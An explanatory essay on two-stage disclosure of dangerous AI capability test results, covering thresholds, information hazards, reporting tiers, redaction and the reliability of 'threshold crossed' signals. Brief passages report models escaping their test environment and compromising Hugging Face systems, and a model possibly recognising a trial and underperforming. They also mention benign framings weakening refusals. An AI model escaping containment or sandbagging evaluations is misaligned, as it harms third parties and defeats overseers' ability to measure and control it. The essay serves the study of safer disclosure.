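# Two-stage disclosure of dangerous AI capability results

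## The disclosure problem and the two-stage answer

Two-stage disclosure is a proposed way of reporting that an AI model has a dangerous ability. A company, or an outside group that tests its models, first reports briefly that a model has crossed a danger threshold set in advance. It later shares the evidence with selected recipients, under conditions. The report is split because the evidence may itself be dangerous. For example, a full record of how a model helped someone plan a weapon contains much of the plan.

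Suppose a company has trained a model but not yet released it. Its biosecurity team recruits volunteers with a basic scientific education and asks them to plan, on paper, the production of a known pathogen. Half of them may use the model, and the other half have only the internet. Specialists grade the plans without knowing who used the model. The group with the model does much better, and several of its plans look workable. The company must then decide whom to tell and what to say. Health officials might want to check their vaccine stocks, and firms that sell synthetic DNA might want to examine their orders more closely. Rival developers, perhaps a few months behind, would want to run the same test. All of them will ask how the company knows. To answer fully, the company would have to share the plans, the prompts that produced them and the graders' notes on which steps were right. It has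 strong reason to keep this material private, because it could help someone produce the pathogen.

The case is invented, but it is close to reality. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from a Washington think tank, describes a study in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a live virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Carrying out a protocol is harder than writing one, and when 153 people attempted multistage laboratory work, the mid-2025 models on trial made no significant difference to whether they finished. AI companies have since become more worried. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI executives expected their coming models to reach the company's high-risk class for biology, and in 2026 Anthropic wrote that its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, "can significantly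 uplift well-resourced threat actors".

### From test to threshold

The test in the invented case is a dangerous capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) sets out the idea and distinguishes it from alignment evaluation, which measures whether a model tends to use its abilities harmfully. The paper lists nine abilities worth testing, including exploiting software flaws, deceiving people and acquiring weapons. Developers have mostly settled on a shorter list. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists assistance with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, automated cyberattacks and autonomous AI research, and adds that some developers also test for deception.

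An evaluation may be a bank of exam questions, a task that the model carries out alone with software tools, or a trial with volunteers like the one above. In each case, testers have to work at elicitation, which means bringing out a model's full ability through prompting, tools or further training. A model that fails under careless prompting may succeed under skilled prompting. The testers want to measure how much the model adds to what a user can already do. CSIS uses the image of a ladder. A state laboratory already has most of the rungs and a novice has few, and the tester asks which of the missing rungs the model supplies, so every result depends on the kind of user as well as the model.

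A score by itself does not oblige anyone to act. A company or law can create that obligation by setting a capability threshold, which is a level of ability, fixed in advance, that requires some response. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could functionally replace the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic placed its Mythos 5.1 model past CB-1 and short of CB-2, "with some uncertainty".

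Developers choose whether to set a threshold for a capability, and that choice can determine whether a test result triggers any response. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares two releases from April 2026 that show this. OpenAI rated its GPT-5.5 model High for cyber ability, one step below the top of its scale, which led to extra safeguards, a trusted-access programme and a published account of the results. The model had completed a cyber test called TLO in two out of ten attempts. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the same test in six out of ten attempts but triggered no protocol under Anthropic's scaling policy because, according to the paper, Anthropic had no cyber threshold.

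A threshold can also take effect without a firm finding that a model has reached it. Under the policy Anthropic described in May 2025, stronger protections became compulsory when a model reached a threshold or when the company had not yet established that the model was far enough below it. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the stricter standard and said it had not determined whether the model needed it. In the accompanying report, Anthropic explained that the model had clearly beaten its predecessor on the key tests, so the company could not rule the need out. The phrase "cannot rule out" is common in this field for a technical reason. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), an international research agenda, warns that tests in general are not yet good enough to exclude a harmful capability.

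### Who learns of a result

The testers are the first to learn of a dangerous result. They may be employees, outside evaluators with access to the company's systems, or an AI security institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, such as the UK's AISI or the US CAISI. They report the result to the company's leaders. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) recommend that one senior employee be formally responsible for reviewing what outside evaluators find, that serious or unresolved concerns go on to the board or a similar body, and that the gravest go to a government body if everything else has failed. They also describe a range of options for informing the public: the company or its evaluators can publish nothing, a bare statement that a review took place, a summary, or a detailed report. They favour detailed reports at least every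 quarter, with a narrow right for the company to black out sensitive passages.

By this point the finding usually exists in several versions. Under Anthropic's 2024 policy, as Pistillo and Stix describe it in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024), ordinary staff would get a summary without the highly sensitive parts, and a smaller group would get a nearly complete text. The US government would be notified if a model needed stronger protections than the baseline, and the public would get summaries when the model was released. Google DeepMind's framework is vaguer, with an aim to share "relevant information" with governments when a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored that commitment at 50 percent, noting that the company keeps discretion over the content.

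Deciding what to tell other companies is especially difficult. A developer discloses a dangerous ability to its rivals so that they can check their own models for it. But dangerous abilities tend to rise with general ability, so the rivals also learn how far ahead the developer is. Shevlane and colleagues worried that a company that found itself behind would spend less time on safety in order to catch up.

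### Information hazards

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk of harm from spreading true information, or from the possibility that it will spread. Some information hazards lie in specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. Others lie in a general idea, because a capable reader who knows that something is possible can work out the rest. An attention hazard is an information hazard in which merely pointing to a danger draws people towards it, even if every fact involved is already public. Bostrom argues that a warning that singles out the most potent ways to do harm shortens the search for an attacker, who would otherwise have to search among countless options. Clumsy concealment can have the same effect, since an adversary who notices it may conclude that the idea is valuable.

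In the invented case, the specifics of the volunteers' plans are hazardous. The company could still create an attention hazard if it left the plans out of its press release and announced only that the model helps people produce a pathogen.

### What two-stage disclosure is

In two-stage disclosure, recipients first get only a short message saying whether a threshold was crossed, called the first-stage signal. Later, under certain conditions, they get the second-stage details, which are the evidence behind that message, including test items, transcripts, methods and scores. A working protocol would also have to name the recipients at each stage, the conditions they accept, and the date, event or decision that releases the details.

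The idea began with concerns about competition rather than weapons. In 2023, Shevlane and colleagues suggested that developers could calm competition by telling each other when a model passed certain dangerous capability thresholds, set high so that the notice revealed little, and waiting until deployment to share more. In TIME's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed that companies tell the public when they first observe a major new capability, but not how they attained it. A government institute could pass the news on without naming the company. They wanted the public to know what companies were building, and the secrets they meant to protect were commercial. Pistillo and Stix worried about both racing and findings leaking to hostile states or groups. They wanted companies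 to report early warning signs to AI security institutes before release, and the institutes to guard the information more tightly the closer a model came to a red line.

OpenAI has already issued something close to a first-stage signal. By 8 August 2026 it had announced that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities", a conclusion it had reached only the night before. Critical is the top level on OpenAI's scale. According to a later update, a model qualifies if it can find and develop working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. On 3 September OpenAI released the model, GPT-6 Astra, and confirmed the rating in its *Safety overview* (2026). This only partly resembles two-stage disclosure in the strict sense, which reserves the details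 for selected recipients. The August post also discussed the results behind the judgment, and OpenAI made both the post and the fuller account public.

Three other practices look similar to two-stage disclosure. One is staged release, in which a developer opens a model to more users step by step as evidence of its safety builds up. Two-stage disclosure concerns knowledge about the model rather than access to it, so a company could practise it with a model it never releases.

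Incident reporting starts from something that has happened. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped their isolated environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. In September ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) carried that company's account of stopping people who had tried to use its models for cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could have led to biological weapons. The company in the invented case has no such event to report, only a test result. (Usage does wander here. Shevlane and colleagues counted the sharing of worrying test results as incident reporting too.)

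In plain redaction, an author writes a document, blacks out the dangerous passages and releases the rest. The reader has to wait until the document is finished and gets no promise about the missing passages. A first-stage signal can go out before anyone has written the full report, and it comes with a way to get the rest. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes an intermediate practice in which a committee that withholds hazardous material publicly logs the kind of material, the members who signed and the date they will reconsider.

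### The argument in six premises

The basic idea is old. Police forces tell each other whether a database holds a match before they hand over the file, software researchers report flaws privately before publishing them, and governments circulate the substance of a secret report without its sources. The case for doing the same with AI test results is that a warning is most useful early, while the details are dangerous to spread, so a company can send the warning now and share the details later with a few recipients. That conclusion rests on six premises.

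1. The signal can be separated from the hazardous details. The sender has to be able to leave out whatever would help someone repeat the result, with another model or in a laboratory, and still have a message left to send.
2. The signal means something definite. A health official who reads that a model has crossed a biological threshold should be able to tell roughly what it can do, and for what sort of user.
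3. The sender can hold the details back and still get them to the right people in time. Secrecy has to last through the interval between the stages, and the biologist or engineer who needs the evidence has to receive it before the danger arrives.
4. The recipient can believe the signal. A company may have reasons to play a danger down before a launch, or to play it up, and the evidence that would settle the matter is exactly what it has kept back.
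5. The signal does not itself do the harm. This covers Bostrom's attention hazard, and also the rival developer who hears the news and speeds up.
6. The recipient can act on the signal. Somebody must have the authority and the means to do something different on the day the message comes, with nothing but the message in hand.

The premises are in tension. If the company says in its signal that the danger is a science graduate using a known virus, a health ministry has more information to act on, but an attacker also learns more about where to look. Restricting access to the evidence further makes a leak less likely but also gives outsiders less reason to believe the company.

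## Which parts of a test result are dangerous to share

The first premise, that a company can separate the signal from the hazardous details, depends on what a test result contains. A person trying to make a pathogen would find some parts of a result very useful and others useless.

### The anatomy of a result

Most results can be divided into eight parts, which the table lists roughly from least to most hazardous. The last column shows what an outside reviewer would lose without each part when trying to judge whether the company's conclusion is right.

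| Part | What a malicious reader could gain | What a reviewer loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Human baseline | Very little | A yardstick, since 50 percent may be better or worse than a specialist would do |
| Score | A way to rank models by usefulness | The size of the effect and its distance from the threshold |
| Threshold verdict | News that the model is worth trying | The company's conclusion |
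| Domain | A direction to search in | Any idea of which defences matter |
| State of safeguards | Knowledge of which protections are weak, and perhaps how to get past them | A way to tell a model that cannot help from one that refuses to |
| Elicitation method | Techniques for getting more out of the model | A way to tell a weak model from a badly tested one |
| Test items | A list of the problems that specialists think matter, perhaps with answers | Evidence that the test measures the danger in question |
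| Model transcripts | The dangerous help itself | A check on the grading |

The first four rows contain nothing anyone could follow in a laboratory. At worst they create an attention hazard by showing people which model to try and for what. The domain reveals more as it gets narrower. An attacker learns almost nothing from "biology", but the name of a particular technique could save them a lot of searching. At the other end of the table, a transcript of the model giving good advice passes that advice on to anyone who reads it. Test items are less direct, but even without answers, a set of hard questions written by specialists shows where those specialists expect a beginner to get stuck.

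A reviewer who has only the score can easily misread it. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives an example from the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory problems. OpenAI reported that its o3 model and the older o1 both scored 59 percent on a version with one correct answer per question. SecureBio, which built the test, later ran both models on its recommended version, which requires the model to pick out every correct answer. On that version o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent, an improvement that the easier version had not shown. OpenAI had stated which format it used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only afterwards. But a sentence on how the format might affect the score would have helped reviewers without helping an attacker.

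Elicitation is much harder to separate. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which prompting, tools and software for working in steps each raised test scores by as much as a significantly larger model would have. A reviewer who does not know what the testers tried therefore cannot tell whether a low score means the model is harmless. But an attacker would want the same information, because a technique that improves a model's performance for a tester will also improve it for an attacker.

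### Deciding who gets what

The AI industry's own proposal, the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, sorts 18 kinds of information about biology tests into three tiers. The Forum drew it up in 2025 from discussions among experts and its member companies.

Tier 1 is for the public and includes the research question, the general domain, the broad design of the test, the expertise of any human participants, the models tested, the method of analysis, the main findings and the study's limitations. Companies would publish full results for public benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and headline results for private ones. They would also publish an example question, after removing hazardous details such as the name of a virus.

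Tier 2 is for trusted networks, which might include government agencies, known researchers, other AI developers and key vendors. They would get a full threat model, which details who might do what harm and how, along with in-depth methods, a detailed interpretation of the results and an outline of the elicitation. For the gravest threats, the Forum would withhold most of the threat model even from them.

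Tier 3 covers specific weaknesses in a model, private question sets and the training data that made a model better at biology. This information stays with those who have to deal with the risk, such as the developer, the evaluator and national security agencies. A company could tell more people about a weakness after fixing it, or after a set period such as 12 months.

Many of the experts wanted companies to publish elicitation details, but too few agreed to put them in Tier 1. The Forum suggests that a company might publish the hours its testers spent and the general approach, for example that the model had tools, and keep the rest within trusted networks.

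Eight of the 18 kinds of information can change tier depending on the result. Some experts wanted more openness when a company argues that its model lacks a dangerous ability, since the details are then less likely to be harmful and outsiders need them to check the argument. When a model crosses a threshold, the Forum accepts that researchers may publish little more than an overall risk level. The public would then get the least evidence for the most alarming results. Letting the result determine what is published could also reveal sensitive information. If a company normally names the branch of biology it tested and then omits it, attentive readers will guess that the branch matters. Bostrom warned about this kind of clumsy concealment. A company could avoid it by deciding in advance which details it will publish regardless of the result.

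The Forum sorts information mainly by kind. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Keivan Navaie sorts it by manner of release and leaves the choice of items to a review committee. His disclosure ladder has four levels:

- L0: researchers publish the code, data, test procedure and overall results.
- L1: they publish the same material with dangerous prompts, model weights or attack details blacked out, and record why.
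- L2: they give the sensitive material to vetted outsiders, who agree to terms.
- L3: they announce now that the material exists and why they are holding it back, and release it once the risk has fallen or defences exist.

L3 is the closest to two-stage disclosure, although its second stage is a general release. To restrict anything, the committee must write down who might misuse it and how, how much harm is plausible, whether redaction or controlled access would be enough, which level applies, and when it will reconsider. The absence of any of these five items is a reason to refuse the restriction. The Forum's tiers have no such procedure.

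Navaie compares this to the drug industry, where companies keep their manufacturing routes secret but publish trial protocols and data on side effects. The comparison fits most of a test result but not all of it, because a drug company can show that a pill works without revealing how to make it, while the best proof that a model can write a workable protocol is the protocol itself.

The Forum would share information more widely only when there is high confidence that this is safe, whereas the Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* (July 2026) recommends that evaluators publish as much as possible, with deliberate exceptions. The three exceptions it lists are datasets with dangerous contents, findings about how to get round a model's safeguards, and test questions that could end up in the training data of later models. Instead of publishing a dangerous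 dataset, evaluators would explain how they built and checked it, and perhaps include some made-up examples.

The last of these exceptions is meant to keep the test valid rather than to prevent misuse. If a model has seen the questions during training, its score no longer shows what it can do on new ones, so even harmless test items often have to stay private. This makes it harder to tell whether an evaluator who withholds items is protecting the public or the test.

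In practice the Forum and the Canadian institute would hold back much the same material. They differ over doubtful cases, where each falls back on its starting presumption. Neither scheme has the legal force of government classification levels. No list can be final, because, as Thurnherr (2025) argues in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share ...?*, the factors behind decisions to share keep changing and need continuous monitoring.

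### What companies leave out

McCaslin and colleagues started from what reviewers need when they wrote STREAM, a standard with 28 criteria for reporting a chemical or biological benchmark. They refined it with comments from 23 experts in government, companies, universities and civil society. The criteria cover the threat the test relates to, how its makers built and graded it, how testers elicited the model's capabilities, how the model performed, the human or other baseline, and how the company interpreted the results. A report earns one point for meeting a criterion in full and half a point for meeting a stated minimum.

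Only information in the report counts, so a company gets no credit for a human baseline that appears in someone else's paper. Because the score measures only the reporting, a company could get full marks for describing a terrible test well.

STREAM also lets a company leave out hazardous details without losing points if it gives them to an independent party, such as an AI security institute, and that party vouches for them in the report. McCaslin and colleagues use an invented test question about modifying a pathogen to show how redaction might work. They black out the pathogen, the property to be changed and the method. They leave in the structure of the question, how many steps were blacked out of the answer, the approximate length of those steps, and the question's difficulty, which is close to the middle for the test. These details let a reviewer see how demanding the task is while giving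 an attacker almost no help.

The outside party's statement is more credible if it had enough access to examine the model properly. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. They describe three levels of access. At the lowest, evaluators can only send the model questions and receive minimal information about it. At the highest, they can examine its inner workings and have comprehensive information. If an evaluator had only the lowest level of access, their statement that the elicitation was thorough is weak evidence.

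Reed and colleagues used STREAM to assess three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two authors independently scored most of the benchmarks, but only one made the first assessment of the Gemini report. All three authors then settled disagreements together and asked the companies' safety teams for comments.

None of the reports came close to meeting the whole standard. On their best-reported benchmarks, Google DeepMind at least partly met 5 of the 19 criteria that applied, and Anthropic 11 of 23. OpenAI met 11 of 20 for one test of laboratory protocols, but 8 of 22 for a set of long questions about biological risks. If each company had copied the best practice of the other two, it could have at least partly met 16 of 23 criteria. None met the other seven, which included printing an example question, describing the elicitation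 in full and stating what evidence would have overturned the conclusion.

These scores probably make the industry look better than it is, because the authors chose reports that were already among the most detailed. But all three authors had helped write STREAM, so they were judging companies by their own view of what matters, and they accept that reasonable people could score some items differently. Three reports from a few months of 2025 are also weak evidence of what companies do today.

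Evidence on later reports is patchy. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) recorded that Anthropic ran its final tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the version it released, which removes one common doubt about such results. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), from a research centre in Norway, compared that report with earlier ones from Anthropic and with some from OpenAI and Google. It found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest results, because these depended on internal test software, proprietary methods, large computing budgets or settings unavailable to the public. OpenAI and Google had similar practices. The centre credited Anthropic with telling readers more than its rivals about test questions that had leaked into training data, but noted that the company had stopped giving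 some of those details. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5*, called OpenAI's report on that model "stingy" compared with Anthropic's recent ones. None of these assessments used STREAM's scoring, so they cannot show how much the scores have changed since 2025.

Outside testers have sometimes disclosed more. SecureBio published its own report on GPT-5.5 in 2026, after a week with two pre-release versions. It stated that OpenAI had turned off the biological content filter for the tests. It also gave the number of questions on the virology test (322) and the model's score (52.0 percent, plus or minus 0.3), and reported that the model beat every human specialist in the comparison. When SecureBio quoted the model on a dangerous task, it replaced the purpose and the correct answers with general descriptions in brackets. But it told readers that harmless-sounding framings sometimes weakened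 the model's refusals. The Forum's tiers are stricter on this point. They would let only trusted networks know that a model can be exploited, even if the model is not named.

### Secrecy and weak evidence

A company that is allowed to withhold details for safety might also withhold them because its evidence is poor, and outsiders cannot easily tell which it has done. In the o3 report, OpenAI judged that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, but it did not say what result would have led it to conclude that they already could, so readers had to take the judgment on trust. McCaslin and colleagues cite cautionary examples from other industries, including Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests, and Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years.

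A company can mislead readers with accurate figures if it reports only part of a test's results. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that companies should report both what a model can do without its safeguards and how well the safeguards hold. If a capable model reliably refuses harmful requests, a company might offer it through its own service, as long as it protects the model from theft and tampering. If a capable model readily complies, the company should not release it in any form until it has better safeguards. An incapable model that complies may be safe for now, but the company has learned that its safeguards will not be good enough for a stronger model.

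Bowen and colleagues tried this on four models from 2024. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored between 70 and 75 percent on questions about dangerous chemistry, but when the researchers made openly dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with about half and o1 with 10 to 15 percent. A reader who saw only the ability scores would have missed this difference. The experiment was small, with 39 openly dangerous requests. The researchers also had no access to versions without safeguards, and they estimated ability with multiple-choice questions that the models seldom refused.

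Bowen and colleagues found that Google had reported results for Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards on. Anthropic had tested versions of its models that rarely refused, but had not reported how the safeguarded versions performed. OpenAI had reported results both with and without safeguards for o1. Meta had published one sentence about Llama 3.1, saying it had detected no meaningful increase in what malicious users could do. Bowen and colleagues propose something close to two-stage disclosure. Companies would at least tell the public whether a model crossed each threshold. Where publishing more is risky, they would give the full methods and results to a government institute, which would write a public summary.

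Most of what companies leave out is not hazardous, and this is the best answer to the worry about weak evidence. Google DeepMind gave no human baselines for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Reed and colleagues found them in published papers. Against those baselines, the model appeared to beat human experts on three of six tests and come close on the rest, though one comparison was loose because the experts had taken a harder version. The baselines did not need to be secret, and neither do margins of error, the number of questions, or what evidence would have changed the company's conclusion. OpenAI published redacted example questions in 2024. The Forum, though cautious, puts risk levels both with and without safeguards in the public tier.

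Safety therefore gives companies a good reason to withhold transcripts, ways around their safeguards and most test items, and a partial reason to withhold elicitation methods. If a company withholds anything else, reviewers can fairly ask for a reason other than safety. The company may have a legitimate one, such as keeping a test out of training data, but it should have to state it.

### One result, split three ways

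The company in the invented case could publish something like this:

> We tested whether our new model helps people with a basic science education to plan the production of a known pathogen. Forty volunteers used the model without safeguards and forty used only the internet. Each had two weeks. Specialists who did not know which group was which judged 15 of the first group's plans workable and 4 of the second's. We had decided in advance that twice as many workable plans from the group using the model would cross our threshold. The trial did not include laboratory work. With safeguards on, the model refused 97 percent of the same requests.

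Every figure here is made up. The statement is longer than a bare first-stage signal, and a more cautious company might disclose only that the model had crossed its biology threshold. But the extra detail is very useful to reviewers, who learn the size of the effect, the comparison group, the decision rule and the state of the safeguards. An attacker learns that the model is capable and well guarded, but gets no biological information.

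The company would also give an AI security institute and a few biosecurity specialists the name of the pathogen, the full threat model, the grading scheme, the elicitation techniques and separate results for each stage of the plans. The institute could then add a sentence to the public statement saying whether the testing was thorough. The company would not share the plans themselves, the conversations that produced them, the graders' corrections or any method of defeating the safeguards, unless a government agency needed one of these to deal with the risk.

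The results for each stage are the hardest to classify as safe or dangerous to share. They could help a firm that sells synthetic DNA decide which orders to check more closely, but could also show an attacker which of the model's answers to trust. The company could let such firms into the trusted group, but each one makes a leak more likely.

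## What "threshold crossed" tells the recipient

Suppose the company in the invented case sends a health ministry one line saying that its model has crossed the company's biology threshold. Contrary to the second premise, that line alone does not tell the official who reads it anything definite, because companies set their thresholds at different levels and their tests are sometimes wrong. Often a company cannot honestly say whether its model has crossed the threshold.

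### Crossed, not crossed and cannot rule out

Anthropic was in that position in May 2025, when it activated its stricter ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. In the same announcement, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, Anthropic said it had ruled out the need for the still stricter ASL-4 protections for Opus 4 and for ASL-3 protections for another new model, Claude Sonnet 4. Reporting the ASL-3 threshold as "crossed" would have overstated what Anthropic knew about Opus 4, while "not crossed" would have hidden its reason for acting. Anthropic also kept the option of removing the protections if further study showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

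People tend to drop the uncertainty from an answer as they pass it on. One commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, was "slightly confused" about the difference between a model reaching ASL-3 and being treated as if it had. Fourteen months after the announcement, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* listed the decision as "Declared crossed (provisionally, precautionary)". An official summarising the paper for a minister might leave out the words in brackets.

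Other cases have followed. In 2025 OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that GPT-5 met its High threshold for biology, but treated the model as though it did. Anthropic (2026) reported in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but added that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgment than it liked. By August, according to the investment platform Webull, Anthropic was acting as though its models had crossed a threshold for chemical and biological weapons. Uncertain answers will probably become more common as models approach the thresholds, so a first-stage signal has to allow for them.

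### Different companies, different thresholds

The contrast between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview in April 2026 shows how much a signal depends on who sends it. Both models were tested on TLO, a cyber test that simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the small units of text that a model processes.

| | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
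| Average steps completed | 22 | 22 |
| Full attacks completed | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Developer's cyber thresholds | High and Critical | None |
| Meets OpenAI's definition of High | Yes | Yes, in the paper's judgment |
| Response under the developer's policy | Extra safeguards, trusted-access programme, published results | None required |

With ten attempts each, the difference between two and six could be luck, but nothing here suggests that Mythos Preview was the weaker model. The UK's AISI also found that Mythos Preview solved 73 percent of a set of expert-level hacking exercises. A government relying on "crossed" signals would have heard about GPT-5.5 alone. Anthropic could take precautions without a threshold, but it could not have reported a crossing, whatever the test results were.

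Anthropic's 2025 policy described dangerous cyber abilities but said the exact threshold was unclear. The company dropped the category when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July still has no cyber threshold.

Even companies that have cyber thresholds measure different things. OpenAI's High level, as worded in April 2025, concerns what a model can do, such as automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Google DeepMind's threshold, from September 2025, concerns consequences, and requires that the model help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale". A model could meet OpenAI's definition but not Google DeepMind's if, for example, few attackers could use it.

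The companies agree more closely on biology. All three have a threshold for helping people with modest skills or resources, and Anthropic and OpenAI both specify known weapons. But OpenAI measures that help against the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind does not mention the user's expertise. In November 2025 Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached its threshold, when Anthropic and OpenAI were already treating models as having reached theirs. A health official with only the three signals could not tell whether Gemini was less capable or Google DeepMind's threshold was higher.

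For automated AI research, Anthropic's threshold includes a doubling of the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much as two years would have before. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes a common threshold, derived from OpenAI's wording, of three months at five times the trend rate of progress. Both amount to one extra year of progress, but a company that only doubled its pace would cross Anthropic's threshold but not the common one.

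Definitions also change within a company. In April 2026 Anthropic conceded that "many models already" met its higher weapons threshold, CB-2, if the wording was read at face value, because they gave "significant help" to people working on novel weapons. In May it adopted the current wording, about replacing rare experts. The new wording probably describes the danger better, but it means that "past CB-2" had a different meaning in June than in April. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has sections on changes to two thresholds since the previous report.

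In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on that document, Mowshowitz expects companies to revise or ignore a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act if a model is obviously risky without technically crossing it. He would still prefer them to honour the thresholds as written.

The consequences of crossing a threshold have changed too. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first policy committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Its current policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company does not commit to following those recommendations unilaterally.

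A "crossed" signal may not concern a particular model. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic reported that it did not consider its new Mythos 5.2 model to have met the threshold for automated AI research, though it was uncertain. The next day it told investors that it had met that threshold. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true. The first was about one model, while the second rested on the company's overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, which the policy allows it to count. Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when.

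A recipient who is told "threshold crossed" needs to know whose threshold it is, which version applies, whether the finding concerns a model or a company, and whether the company observed the crossing or expects it. These details fit in two sentences and wouldn't help an attacker much.

### How often the answer is wrong

Even with a clear threshold, a test will sometimes give the wrong answer. Suppose a test comes out positive for 90 percent of the models that have a dangerous ability and for 10 percent of those that lack it. Suppose also that 1 model in 20 has the ability. Of 1,000 models, 50 have it, and the test catches 45 of them. The other 950 lack it, but 95 of them test positive anyway. That makes 140 "crossed" signals, of which 45 are right, or 32 percent. (Police forces face a similar problem with chance matches in large DNA databases.)

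The result depends heavily on how common the ability is among the models tested. The last column of the table shows the result if poor elicitation reduces the share of capable models the test catches from 90 percent to 40 percent.

| Models that have the ability | "Crossed" is right | "Not crossed" is wrong | "Not crossed" is wrong, with weak elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 32% | 0.6% | 3.4% |
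| 1 in 5 | 69% | 2.7% | 14% |
| 1 in 2 | 90% | 10% | 40% |

A company that tests every minor update is likely to be near the top row, and one that tests only its most advanced new models may be nearer the bottom. The recipient should therefore not be equally confident in the same signal from both companies.

Independent confirmation helps a great deal. If a second test has the same error rates but makes its mistakes on different models, a second positive result raises the chance that the signal is right from 32 to 81 percent. A negative result cancels the first and returns the chance to 5 percent. But if the second team uses the same questions and grading, it may repeat every false alarm, in which case a second positive result leaves the chance at 32 percent.

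Outside review can also correct how a company describes a result, as happened with Anthropic's August report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public version said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version added that a factor above 2 was plausible. METR, a non-profit evaluator, read the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had crossed the early warning threshold by then. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic nonetheless leaned towards thinking they had not.

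METR worked from Anthropic's own data, so any errors in the data would have carried over into its conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also reported that much of what Anthropic had redacted had several plausible interpretations. After reading the public text, Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the project and had not seen the unredacted report.

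Weak elicitation mostly makes the "not crossed" answer less reliable. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, though it thought it was unlikely to have substantially underestimated its models. On TLO, raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59 percent, with no sign of levelling off. A model that fails at one budget may therefore succeed at a larger one.

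A model may also recognise that it is being tested and do worse. In Anthropic's trials of how much its models improve people's laboratory protocols, Opus 4 multiplied scores by 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just below the warning level of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance. The next model, Opus 4.6, was slightly less helpful. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* suggests that this model may have recognised the trial, but the samples were small and the published figures had no margins of error, so the drop may have been chance.

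When testers make only a few attempts, chance has a large effect on the result. A model that completes an attack one time in five has an 11 percent chance of failing ten times in a row, and one that succeeds only one time in 20 has a 40 percent chance of at least one success in ten attempts. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes a common cyber threshold of any full completion of TLO at the fixed budget. The paper tries to prevent a single lucky run from triggering the threshold by requiring the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, but with the type of interval it specifies, one success is always enough. The threshold may still be sensible for a cautious regulator, but a recipient should know that one success in ten runs could have triggered it.

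### Zones instead of a yes or no

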